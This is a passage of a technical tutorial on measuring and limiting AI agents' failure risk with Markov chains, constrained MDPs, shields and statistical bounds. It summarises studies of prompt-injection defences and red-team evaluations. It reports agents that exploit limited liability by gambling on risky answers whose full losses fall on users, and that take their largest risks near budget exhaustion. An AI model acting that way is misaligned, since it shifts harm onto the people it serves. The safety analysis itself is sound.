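A mean time to failure of 110 steps can make a system seem safer than it is. One agent in ten has failed by step 15, half have failed by step 77, and 63% have failed by step 110. The mean is higher than the median because a few agents last several hundred steps. A system that failed at step 1 in half its runs and at step 219 in the other half would be even worse, but it would have the same mean.

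The mean time to a violation may also be longer than any real task. Dhodapkar and Pishori's transition table implies a mean of about 14 steps from the lowest risk level to a violation, but their runs averaged only 8.3 steps. Backward recursion is a better way to calculate the risk of a task that short.

### The hazard curve and its limit

The survival probabilities also give the hazard at each step. For an agent that starts in Normal, the chance of failing by step 2 is 0.3% and the chance of failing by step 3 is 0.801%. The hazard at step 3 is therefore (0.00801 − 0.003)/(1 − 0.003), or about 0.50%. The same calculation gives the whole hazard curve, here for both possible starting states:

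| Step | Hazard from Normal | Hazard from Strained |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.30% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.73% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.91% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.93% | 0.95% |
| Limit | 0.94% | 0.94% |

The average hazard changes over time only because the mix of Normal and Strained among the surviving agents changes. When they all start in Strained, many either fail or return to Normal, so the average hazard falls, and someone who saw only this case might think the agent was learning to be careful. The hazard rises when they all start in Normal, which might look like the agent becoming more dangerous. A five-step trial could therefore be a poor guide to a longer deployment.

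Both curves approach the same limit because the mix of surviving agents converges to about 90.6% in Normal and 9.4% in Strained. If the mix has already reached these proportions, then after one more step 89.8% of those agents are in Normal, 9.3% are in Strained and 0.94% have failed. Each surviving group is 0.9906 times its previous size, so the proportions among survivors stay the same.

In matrix terms, if μ is the row of these proportions, μQ = λμ. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q, and μ is the matching left eigenvector, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. For a two-by-two matrix, the eigenvalues are the solutions of a quadratic equation, which in this case is

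λ² − 1.67λ + 0.673 = 0.

Its solutions are 0.9906 and 0.6794. The long-run hazard is 1 minus the larger solution, or 0.94%. Each step multiplies the hazard's distance from this limit by about 0.6794/0.9906, a reduction of roughly 31%.

The mix μ is the quasi-stationary distribution. Unlike the stationary distribution, it describes only the agents that have not failed. *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains* (2024) traces the idea to Wright's 1931 work on gene frequencies and the name to Bartlett, who studied populations that change through births and deaths. If an agent's starting state is drawn from μ, its hazard is the same at every step (*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains*, 2019), so the constant-hazard formula at the beginning of this section is exact, with p = 0.0094.

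Among agents that start in any other way, the mix approaches μ if they can move between all the non-failed states and are not locked into a repeating cycle. The starting state still has a lasting effect on how many survive. After the first few steps, survival is approximately

1.03 × 0.9906ᵗ from Normal and 0.71 × 0.9906ᵗ from Strained.

An agent that starts in Strained therefore has about 69% of the long-run survival chance of one that starts in Normal. These relative chances, 1 for Normal and 0.69 for Strained, form the right eigenvector of Q. The left eigenvector describes how surviving agents are distributed across the states in the long run.

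The largest eigenvalue alone can be misleading for short tasks. The long-run hazard alone gives a ten-step risk of 9.0%, but the true figure is 6.3% starting from Normal and 34.9% starting from Strained. The long-run hazard can also understate the risk in the most dangerous part of a run. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model the risk level never falls, so the eigenvalues are the probabilities of staying at each level. The largest is 0.93, for the critical level, where all long-surviving agents end up. This gives a long-run hazard of 7%, although an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step.

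### Learning the long-run hazard from data

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the largest eigenvalue and its right eigenvector for robots, which have too many states to list in a table, in *EigenSafe*. They did so partly because the right eigenvector shows which states are safer than others. The probability of staying safe forever can't show this because it is usually zero from every state.

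The method builds on power iteration, a standard way to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. It first gives every safe state a score of 1. In each round, it replaces each state's score with the average score one step later, counting failure as zero, and then rescales the scores so that the highest is 1. This is backward recursion for the survival probability, with rescaling to stop the numbers from shrinking to zero. In the office example, the score for Strained is 0.90 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.70 after ten, and it approaches 0.69. The factor by which the scores shrink in each round before rescaling approaches 0.9906.

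EigenSafe trains a neural network to do something similar without knowing the transition probabilities. It uses recorded steps to learn a score for each combination of state and action, and a single number γ that estimates the eigenvalue. Training reduces the squared difference between the score at the next step and γ times the current score, with the next score set to zero if the robot has failed. Another term keeps the highest score close to 1, because otherwise a score of zero everywhere would fit perfectly.

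Scoring actions as well as states makes it possible to compare choices. In the office example, the cautious action would score 1 in Normal and the risky action 0.69. In Strained, they would score 0.77 and 0.34. The risky action in Strained scores less than half as much as the cautious one because it fails half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in Strained.

Jang and colleagues first tested EigenSafe in four simulated tasks, including a hopping robot that had to keep its body above a certain height and a four-legged robot that had to carry a ball without dropping it. They modified soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to require that the eigenvalue be close to 1. They compared this version with the unmodified algorithm and two other safe reinforcement learning methods, RESPO and EFPPO, using four training runs per method. They measured total reward and the number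 of steps before the first failure, and report that EigenSafe balanced these two measures better than the other methods in all four tasks.

The estimated eigenvalue rose towards 1 during training, but an eigenvalue near 1 is good evidence of safety only if the estimate is very precise. Over 400 steps, the length of the longest simulated runs, about 33% of runs fail if the eigenvalue is 0.999 and about 4% fail if it is 0.9999. The number of steps before the first failure is therefore better evidence of safety in these experiments than the estimated eigenvalue.

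The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. They trained a policy to imitate 150 successful and 203 failed human demonstrations. At every step, this policy proposed 50 actions and EigenSafe scored them. The arm did best when it took the action with the tenth-highest score, and was then both safer and more successful than a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. In one unfiltered run that ended in a spill, the score dropped when the gripper took an unsteady hold of the bowl, well before any almonds fell.

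Always taking the highest-scoring action worked less well. Jang and colleagues say this is because the top score often belongs to an unusual action unlike anything in the training data, so the network's estimate for it is unreliable. They tested each setting only 20 times, which is too few to show that taking the action with the tenth-highest score works better than taking, say, the one with the fifteenth.

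EigenSafe may also overestimate how safe some states are early in training if the policy and the scores are learned at the same time. This is when the robot is most likely to visit those states by accident. The method depends on recorded failures, and may fail to distinguish safe regions from those where it has little data. For the almond task, the researchers deliberately collected at least 50 examples of each of four types of failure, which was practical because spilled almonds are easy to replace.

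## Choosing a risk limit and a policy that meets it

Someone who can calculate a policy's risk still has to decide how much risk to accept and then find a policy that does useful work within that limit. Both tasks depend on what the limit applies to, such as average cost, the probability of failure or the cost of the worst runs.

### What to limit

The standard framework is the constrained MDP, which gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The aim is to maximize expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) sets out the theory. Because costs stay separate from rewards, the designer doesn't have to decide how many finished assignments a leak is worth. If entering an absorbing unsafe state has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the expected total cost equals the reach probability. *Reinforcement Learning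 of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* therefore treats a limit on the reach probability as a special case of a constrained MDP.

Frequent small harms and rare large ones can have the same expected cost. Suppose that on each assignment, agent A has a 10% chance of leaking a memo, which costs $10,000, and agent B has a 0.1% chance of leaking the customer database, which costs $1,000,000. Both agents have an expected cost of $1,000 per assignment.

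| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Probability of a leak | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of assignments | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The agents are equally dangerous by expected cost, but A is a hundred times worse by reach probability, because that measure doesn't include how bad a leak is. The last row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.95, which is higher for B. CVaR includes severity, but only for the worst 5% of assignments.

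CVaR tells us nothing beyond the probability of failure when there is only one kind of failure and it either happens or doesn't. Suppose a failure has a cost of 1 and a probability of 1%. The worst 5% of runs then include all the failures, and one in five of those runs fails, so the CVaR, which is their average cost, is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. In general, the CVaR is the probability of failure divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. A CVaR limit of 0.2 is therefore the same as a 1% limit on the probability of failure. Above 5%, CVaR is less informative than the probability, because agents that fail in 5% and in 50% of runs both score 1.

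When severity does vary, a spectral risk measure can give the very worst outcomes more weight than the merely bad ones. Its formula is

M = ∫ σ(u) F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of runs does not exceed, α is the cutoff where the tail begins, and the weights σ(u) integrate to 1 and never decrease as u rises. CVaR is the special case with equal weights. Any such measure is hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. There is a 61% chance that 500 assignments by agent B would include no leak, which would make its estimated CVaR zero.

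### Discounting hides late failures

Many algorithms discount costs in the same way as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant hazard of 0.001, the discounted probability of failure is

0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

This agent is certain to fail eventually, but it would meet a limit of 10%. The office agent without a safe ending is also certain to fail, but it scores 47% with a discount factor of 0.99 and 14% with 0.95.

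The 9% is the true probability of failure for an agent whose run has a 1% chance of ending harmlessly after each step. A discounted limit is therefore reasonable if runs really end that way, after about 100 steps on average. If the designer chose a discount factor of 0.99 because it makes learning more stable, the limit is based on run lengths that don't match the real deployment.

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, tested how much this matters for a pendulum that a motor must keep nearly upright. They calculated the starting positions from which some policy could keep it within bounds forever, and compared them with those found by a discounted method. The discounted method included a few unsafe positions at discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98, and noticeably more at 0.97. From each of these unsafe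 positions, every policy has some chance of letting the pendulum fall out of bounds.

### A tail-risk budget for AI agents

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a spectral risk measure to language-model agents that use tools. The state contains the user's request, the agent's observations so far and its accumulated safety cost. A set of rules and a language model together score the cost of each step, for example by looking for secrets in the arguments of a tool call. All the steps of a run share one budget.

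Before each step, the method samples several possible outputs for the proposed action and scores them. It then compares a weighted average of the highest scores with the remaining budget. The agent goes ahead if the average is smaller than the budget; if it is larger, the method rejects the action and the agent tries another. After several rejections, for example three, the run ends with a standard safe reply. A risky step early in the run leaves less of the budget for later steps.

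Pan and colleagues tested the method against attacks on four language models. With the method, malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 45% of the time on average, compared with 77% without a defence and 64% with the best alternative in that test. For instructions hidden in material the agent reads, the figures were 30%, 49% and 46%. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. With a larger budget, the agents finished more tasks, but more attacks also succeeded.

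Removing the shared budget worsened results the most in every model. Replacing the tail measure with a plain average also worsened results, raising the success rate of attacks through the prompt from 48% to 78% for GPT-5.2. Some of that increase may be because an average is never higher than the matching tail measure, so the same budget becomes a looser limit.

The method does not directly limit the probability of a disaster. Pan and colleagues recommend a budget of about 20, but this is in the units of their scoring system and can't be read as the probability of a leak. The check also looks only one step ahead. Opening a confidential file leaks nothing by itself, so it uses up budget only if the scorer detects the danger. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss, since 20 samples would miss an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 98% of the time.

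### Finding the best policy with a linear programme

If the transition probabilities are known, a linear programme can find the best policy within a limit on expected cost. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers.

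In the version of the office example with a safe ending, suppose the agent in Strained can either carry on as before or hand the assignment to a person. Handing over ends the run safely but leaves the assignment unfinished. Let x_N be the expected number of visits to Normal, and let x_C and x_H be the expected numbers of times the agent carries on and hands over in Strained. Visits to a state must equal arrivals in it, counting the start as an arrival, so

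x_N = 1 + 0.96 x_N + 0.20 x_C

x_C + x_H = 0.03 x_N + 0.70 x_C

The probability of finishing is 0.01 x_N and the probability of a leak is 0.10 x_C. If the agent always carries on, both are 50%. If it always hands over, it never leaks but finishes only 25% of assignments. With a 10% limit on leaks, the solution is x_C = 1, x_N = 30 and x_H = 0.6, and the agent finishes 30% of assignments.

The policy can also be calculated from the visit counts. In Strained, the agent carries on 1 time for every 0.6 times it hands over, so at each step there it should carry on with probability 1/1.6 = 62.5%. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), which uses the discounted version of this linear programme, notes that the best policy may have to be random when there is a limit. Some deterministic policy is always among the best in a problem like this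 if there is no limit. Here, a deterministic policy that treats every visit to Strained alike would either finish 25% of the time with no leaks or finish 50% of the time with far too many leaks.

Solving the programme for several risk limits is a good way to choose one, because it shows how much each extra unit of risk would improve the result. Omidi and colleagues do this for a ship that must reach a port in a windy river without hitting an island or leaving the channel. The ship can also anchor permanently in shallow water.

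| Accident limit | Reaches port | Anchors | Has an accident |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 35% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

As the risk limit rises from 5% to 15%, each extra percentage point of accidents raises the arrival rate by about 3.2 points. Above 15%, each one raises it by only about 1.5 points. A limit of 35% has no effect, because even a captain who cared only about reaching the port would have an accident in 33.1% of voyages.

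Linear programmes become impractical when there are many states. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* instead solves one over a small tree of possible futures at each step, and uses a predictor learned from earlier runs to estimate the reward and risk beyond the tree. After every action it recalculates how much risk the agent may still take. Suppose the overall limit is 10%, the action had two equally likely outcomes, and the plan accepted a 5% risk after the outcome that did not occur. That outcome contributed 0.5 × 5% = 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which leaves 7.5 points for the outcome that did occur. Since that outcome had a probability of 0.5, the agent may now take a risk of 7.5%/0.5 = 15%. The method handled problems with about 6.5 million states, compared with 752 states for an earlier method that solved linear programmes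 over all the states. Unlike those linear programmes, it does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit.

### Replacing the limit with a penalty

A limit and a penalty are closely related. In the office example, each extra percentage point of permitted leaks raises the share of finished assignments by half a point. The limit and the penalty therefore agree when the penalty for a leak equals half a finished assignment. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that for a broad class of problems, an approach based on such penalties gives the same best value as the constrained problem.

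Replacing the limit with a penalty for leaks doesn't work here, because no penalty alone reliably produces the best policy for a 10% limit. If a finished assignment earns 1 and the penalty for a leak is below 0.5, the agent should always carry on, and it will leak data in half its runs. If the penalty is above 0.5, it should always hand over. At exactly 0.5, every policy earns the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the one with a 10% leak rate over the others.

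A penalty is better suited to making failure as unlikely as possible. *ROSARL* gives a formula for how large it must be:

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C.

D is the longest expected duration of a run, over all starting states and all policies under which runs eventually end. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. The penalty has to be large if runs are long, because the agent can collect a lot of reward before it reaches an unsafe state. It also has to be large if the agent has little control, because being careful then improves its chances only slightly.

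For the office agent with the option to hand over, D is 55 steps and C is 2/3, so the formula gives a penalty of 82.5 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent is rewarded only for finishing, any penalty above 0.5 is enough. The formula's value is much higher because it is meant to work for any rewards between 0 and 1, including a reward for every step the agent keeps working. *ROSARL* also states that any penalty below the formula's value produces an unsafe policy whatever the rewards are, which the office example contradicts.

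Calculating D and C requires comparing all policies, so the method estimates the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted. Choosing a very large penalty instead makes the agent take longer to learn its task.

### When the best policy needs a memory

Suppose the office agent can't hand over its work. In Strained it can only carry on or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. A stationary policy that carries on with probability 62.5% no longer meets the 10% limit. Waiting only delays the next attempt, so the agent eventually leaks data in 50% of runs, as it would with any other probability above zero. The only stationary policy within the limit is to wait forever in Strained, so the agent finishes 25% of assignments.

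An agent with a memory can do better. It makes one random choice when it first reaches Strained. With probability 20% it carries on for the rest of the run, and otherwise it waits forever. This agent leaks data in 10% of runs and finishes 30% of them, the same as if it could hand over.

Omidi and colleagues study reach-avoid problems, in which the agent must maximise the probability of reaching a goal while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe state below a limit. They prove that, for any margin below 1, there is a problem where a time-dependent policy within the limit has a higher probability of reaching the goal, by at least that margin, than every stationary policy within the limit.

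Their example has a starting state, a goal and an unsafe state, and the last two are absorbing. In the starting state, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try to move. Each try leaves it in place with probability 0.9. If it does move, it enters the unsafe state with probability β and the goal with probability 1 − β. The limit on the probability of ever entering the unsafe state is β(1 − β).

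With β = 0.2 the limit is 16%. Any stationary policy that sometimes tries will keep trying until it reaches either the goal or the unsafe state, so it ends in the unsafe state 20% of the time and breaks the limit. The only stationary policy within the limit never tries, so it never reaches the goal. But if the agent chooses randomly once, at the start, between always trying (with probability 80%) and always waiting (20%), it ends in the unsafe state 0.8 × 20% = 16% of the time and reaches the goal 64% of the time.

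The agent doesn't need to remember the lottery's result if it knows how many steps have passed. It can try with probability 80% at the first step, 58% after ten steps in the starting state, 33% after twenty and 2% after fifty. At every step, this gives the same probability of being in each state as the lottery. The chances of trying have a finite sum, so the agent may never try again, much as falling hazards can leave a positive chance of surviving forever. A simpler rule, which is to try at most 15 times and then wait, works almost as well. With it, the agent reaches the goal 63.5% of the time with a 15.9% risk.

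A margin close to 1 requires a very particular limit. With β = 0.01, the limit is 0.99% and the lottery reaches the goal 98% of the time, while the permitted stationary policy never does. If the operator raised the limit to 1%, the agent could try at every step and reach the goal 99% of the time. In the ship example, the gains were much smaller. Omidi and colleagues compared their method, which switches once at a random time between two stationary policies, with a stationary policy built from the same linear programme. At three of twelve limits there was no difference. At the others, the switching policy raised the probability of reaching the port by 0.3% to 16% in relative terms, and the largest relative increase was from 13.8% to 16.0%. The best possible stationary policy might have come closer to the switching policy.

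For many problems, stationary policies do suffice:

- If the only aim is to avoid the unsafe state forever, a deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state. Omidi and colleagues also show that a stationary policy suffices in a reach-avoid problem if the limit has no effect on the best policy.
- If rewards and costs are discounted, every policy has the same expected discounted visits as some randomised stationary policy, as *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) explains. Nothing that depends only on those visits can improve with memory.
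- If the limit applies to the long-run average cost, a randomised stationary policy is enough when every policy leads to a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) relies on this result. It doesn't cover a reach-avoid problem, where the agent can end up permanently in either the goal or the unsafe state.
- For undiscounted total costs, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, prove that randomised stationary policies suffice under certain technical conditions. The office agent that can hand over is a simple case, because all its runs end.

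When the limit covers a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. On the last step, for example, the office agent can open a confidential file in Normal without any risk of a leak before the horizon. The modeller can make the policy stationary by adding the number of remaining steps to the state, just as adding the result of the lot to the state makes the lottery stationary.

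### Shields that block risky actions

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those it doesn't allow. It works with any agent, including one whose policy nobody understands, but it needs a model of the environment. If the risk limit is zero, the shield can block every action that makes failure possible when the agent could have avoided it. This guarantees safety and never interferes with an agent that is already safe.

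Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always keep agents within the limit without interfering with agents that already meet it. In their example, the limit is 50%, and chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, the agent can act safely or take an action that certainly leads to failure. An agent that takes the bad action in only one of the states is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always fails. When an agent proposes the bad action in one state, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the bad action in both states, it lets through the agent that always fails. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a safe agent that takes the action only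 there.

The shield therefore needs an assumption about how the agent would have acted on the paths it did not take. An optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have been as careful as possible on those paths. For each choice, it multiplies the extra risk by the probability of reaching that point and adds the result to a running total. It intervenes only when the total exceeds the allowance. A pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other paths, and allows a risky action only after the agent has been careful enough to offset the risk.

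Both assumptions work badly for the office agent that can hand over. With a 10% limit, the optimistic shield would never intervene, because any single path to Strained has a probability of at most 3% and so adds little to the total. The agent could then leak data in half its runs. The pessimistic shield would make the agent hand over every time. A better shield would let the agent carry on in Strained with a probability of up to 62.5% at each step, which keeps the risk at or below 10% whatever the agent does.

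Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any more policies would make it unsafe, and prove that a saturated shield always exists. There are usually many, since the designer can divide the risk allowance in different ways. In the two-state example, one saturated shield allows the bad action only in the first state, and another allows it with up to 50% probability in both.

They also give a method for building such shields from records of an agent's choices. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one by one, adding each if the worst policy the shield permits would still meet the limit. The method can also update the shield while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If the shield changed during a run, it could allow the full permitted risk in whichever state the agent happened to reach, and the agent in the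 two-state example would be allowed to fail in both states.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in three grid worlds and a power management problem. In the power management problem, one agent failed 48% of the time without a shield. An older kind of shield, which blocks an action if it raises the risk too much at that step, blocked none of this agent's proposed actions, even with a limit of 1%. A shield built from recorded choices kept the risk at 1% and allowed 79% of choices, only slightly more than the 77% allowed by a shield that permitted no avoidable risk. For a delivery drone with a 20% limit, the shield built from recorded choices allowed 66% of choices and the one that permitted no avoidable risk allowed 21%. All these guarantees assume that the model's transition probabilities are correct.

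### How an absorbing failure changes the agent's attitude to risk

If failure ends the run, an agent that maximises expected reward can become very cautious or very reckless, depending on how close it is to failure and how much time is left. This can happen even though such an agent is supposed to be indifferent to risk.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards, and whose run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent can never lose more than it has left, so it ignores the part of a loss that exceeds its budget. The researchers compare this to limited liability, which protects a company's owners from debts the company can't pay.

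In their main example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant has three options:

| Action | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

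The moderate answer is best on average. But if only one round remains and the budget is 10, a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both count as only 10 for the assistant. The detailed answer then looks best because it is the less likely of the two to upset the user. The human or company behind the assistant still bears the full loss.

When many rounds remain, losing the user means losing all future rewards. An assistant with a low budget should then ask for more detail and build up satisfaction slowly, even though this brings little reward. This change may require a long horizon. In the researchers' calculations, the assistant stopped choosing the risky answer when the horizon was between 100 and 200 rounds. An assistant with a large enough budget gives the moderate answer, since a single bad result won't end the conversation.

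Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, because the agent would still lose only its remaining 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer must instead raise the reward for an alternative that can't lead to the bad outcome, such as asking for more detail. The penalty in *ROSARL* works because the agent receives it in full when it enters the unsafe state. A designer who relies on penalties should therefore check that training still counts them when they come at the end of a run.

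The researchers also gave five language models a small gambling problem. The player starts with $1 and in each of three rounds either takes a certain $1 or tosses a coin to win or lose $10. Running out of money ends the game. Gambling first is slightly better, with an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 all gambled when told to think for as long as they needed, and all took the dollar when told to answer quickly. The other two models, without extended reasoning, took the dollar, and all five did so in a ten-round game. The researchers say this is only a demonstration with a few prompts, but it suggests that better reasoning can make a model more willing to exploit limited liability.

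*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) finds a similar reversal in agents that receive a fixed penalty for a catastrophe. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, and they weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Chen's agent has none of these preferences built in, and only maximises its discounted reward while moving up and down a line with an absorbing catastrophic state at zero.

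In one of Chen's growing environments, the safe action gains 1 and the risky action gains 24 with probability 65% or loses 30 otherwise. The risky action is better on average, but the agent takes the safe action in the 30 positions nearest the catastrophe. In a declining environment, the safe action loses 16 and the risky action gains 30 with probability 40% or loses 50 otherwise. The risky action is now worse on average, but the agent takes it in the 16 positions nearest the catastrophe. Ruin is certain in this environment under any policy, but a win postpones it. Postponing the penalty helps only because of discounting, so the discount factor affects the agent's behaviour as well as the measurement of its risk.

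Chen also calculates the ratio of the future value the agent loses after a losing gamble to the future value it gains after a winning one. Far from the catastrophe in the growing environment, this ratio is about 2.2, close to the usual estimate of 2.25 for people. The match depends on the chosen numbers, since with equal gains and losses the ratio ranges from 1.55 when the agent wins 55% of the time to 4.34 when it wins 80%. The ratio also has little influence on what the agent does at that distance, because both changes in future value shrink towards zero and the agent takes the action with the higher average. The change in behaviour near the catastrophe matters more for safety.

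An agent that behaves sensibly with plenty of budget and time may therefore gamble when it is short of both, so tests should include runs that start close to failure. If developers train an agent with a safety budget like the one Pan and colleagues use, and end the run when that budget is exhausted, they create another absorbing state. The agent could then learn to take its biggest risks just before the budget runs out.

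## Estimating transition probabilities from recorded runs

The calculations so far began with a table of transition probabilities. For a real agent, we have to estimate that table from logs of what the agent did. The estimate can be wrong because there were too few runs or because the runs were mislabeled. Even a perfectly estimated table is misleading if the agent doesn't behave like a Markov chain.

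### From logs to a risk figure

The first task is to label every recorded step with a state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which does this automatically for language-model agents. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool and whether there was an error, then groups similar steps into states. For a risk estimate, it is usually better to define the states by hand, because steps that look alike can differ in danger, such as using the same tool to email a colleague or a competitor.

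The next step is to count the transitions. Suppose engineers let ten copies of the office agent run until each had leaked data, and the totals happened to match the averages exactly:

| From | To Normal | To Strained | To Unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 970 | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Strained | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |

The frequency estimate is each count divided by its row total, so the estimate for the step from Strained to Unsafe is 10/100 = 0.10. If some runs stop early, for example because of a time limit, the engineers should still count the transitions they saw. Time limits mostly cut off long runs without a leak, so discarding those runs would make the agent look more dangerous than it is.

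Frequency estimates fail when an event is possible but hasn't happened yet. There is a 12% chance that 20 steps from Strained include no leak. The estimate would then be zero, and the model would predict that the agent never fails. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding 1 to every count:

estimated P(i → j) = (count of i → j + 1) / (total from i + number of possible next states).

With three possible next states and no leaks in 20 steps, add-one smoothing gives a leak probability of 1/23, or 4.3%, instead of 0%. With 10 leaks in 100 steps, it gives 11/103, or 10.7%, instead of 10%. Smoothing changes the estimate less as data accumulate.

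Smoothing can also overstate risk. If the engineers added 1 to every cell of the table, the agent would appear to have a 0.1% chance of going straight from Normal to Unsafe, even though that transition is impossible. *ProbGuard* therefore adds 1 only to transitions that the modeller has declared possible. The problem remains for failures that are possible but very rare. An agent with a true hazard of one in a million per step will probably show no failure in 1,000 steps. Its smoothed hazard is then about 0.1% per step, and the model predicts a 63% chance of failure over the next 1,000 steps, a figure that depends mostly on the sample size.

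Each estimate also needs an interval. For 10 leaks in 100 steps, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. This calculation assumes that the 100 steps are independent, but steps from the same run may be correlated. TraceToChain also uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples whole runs from the logs with replacement and re-estimates the transition probabilities from each sample. This keeps the steps of a run together, so the resulting interval reflects differences between runs. But if no recorded run contains a failure, none of the samples will either, so the bootstrap can't show how uncertain the estimated failure probability is.

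The modeller can calculate the risk for many plausible tables of transition probabilities and report the range. The model should also be able to predict runs that the modeller set aside before choosing the states. If the modeller sets them aside later, the choice of states may already have been fitted to them.

TraceToChain checks its model in two ways. The first check compares the predicted and actual times at which runs succeed. The second tests whether letting the next state depend on the previous state as well as the current one improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. In 15 artificial datasets with this dependence, the timing check rejected none of the models and the second check rejected all of them. A chain can therefore reproduce the overall timing of successes well and still be wrong about how the agent moves between states. The timing check uses only successful runs,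 so anyone estimating risk should repeat it for failed runs.

The procedure's main test used seven artificial sets of 400 runs, with half of each set held back for testing. The predicted probability of success by a given step was never more than 5.3 percentage points from the observed share of runs that had succeeded by then. Since the test data came from Markov chains, this shows that the procedure can recover a chain if there is one, but not that real agents behave like chains. An error of 5.3 points would also be far too large for an operator whose risk limit is 1%.

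Some questions can be answered without a transition table. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, calculate limits on the probability of a violation from whole sampled runs. Their method doesn't require the Markov property, but it does require the sampled runs to resemble those in deployment. They call this assumption "trivial", but it seems to be the hardest one to satisfy. A transition table is still useful when failures are rare but near misses are common, or when the operator wants to know the risk over a different horizon or from the agent's current state.

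### When no failure has been observed

If an agent fails each of n independent trials with probability p, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

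Medical researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975, and drug companies use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit on the rate, and the best estimate may be much lower.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a common set of such tests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 0.57%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Passing all 520 prompts is also weak evidence that a model has improved, since a model with a failure rate of 0.1% is 77% as likely to do so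 as one with a rate of 0.05%.

When testing an agent, engineers should normally count a whole run as one trial. To show at 95% confidence that the risk of failure over 1,000 steps is below 1%, they need 299 runs of 1,000 steps without a failure, or about 300,000 steps. If one run fails, they need about 470 runs to support the same claim. Small tests are easy to pass by luck. For example, the office agent has a 6.3% chance of leaking data in a ten-step task, so it would complete 20 such tasks without a leak 27% of the time.

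The trials must also be independent. Suppose engineers run ten tasks 30 times each and see no failures. If the 300 runs are independent, the upper limit is 1%. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, the runs count as only ten trials, and the limit is 26%.

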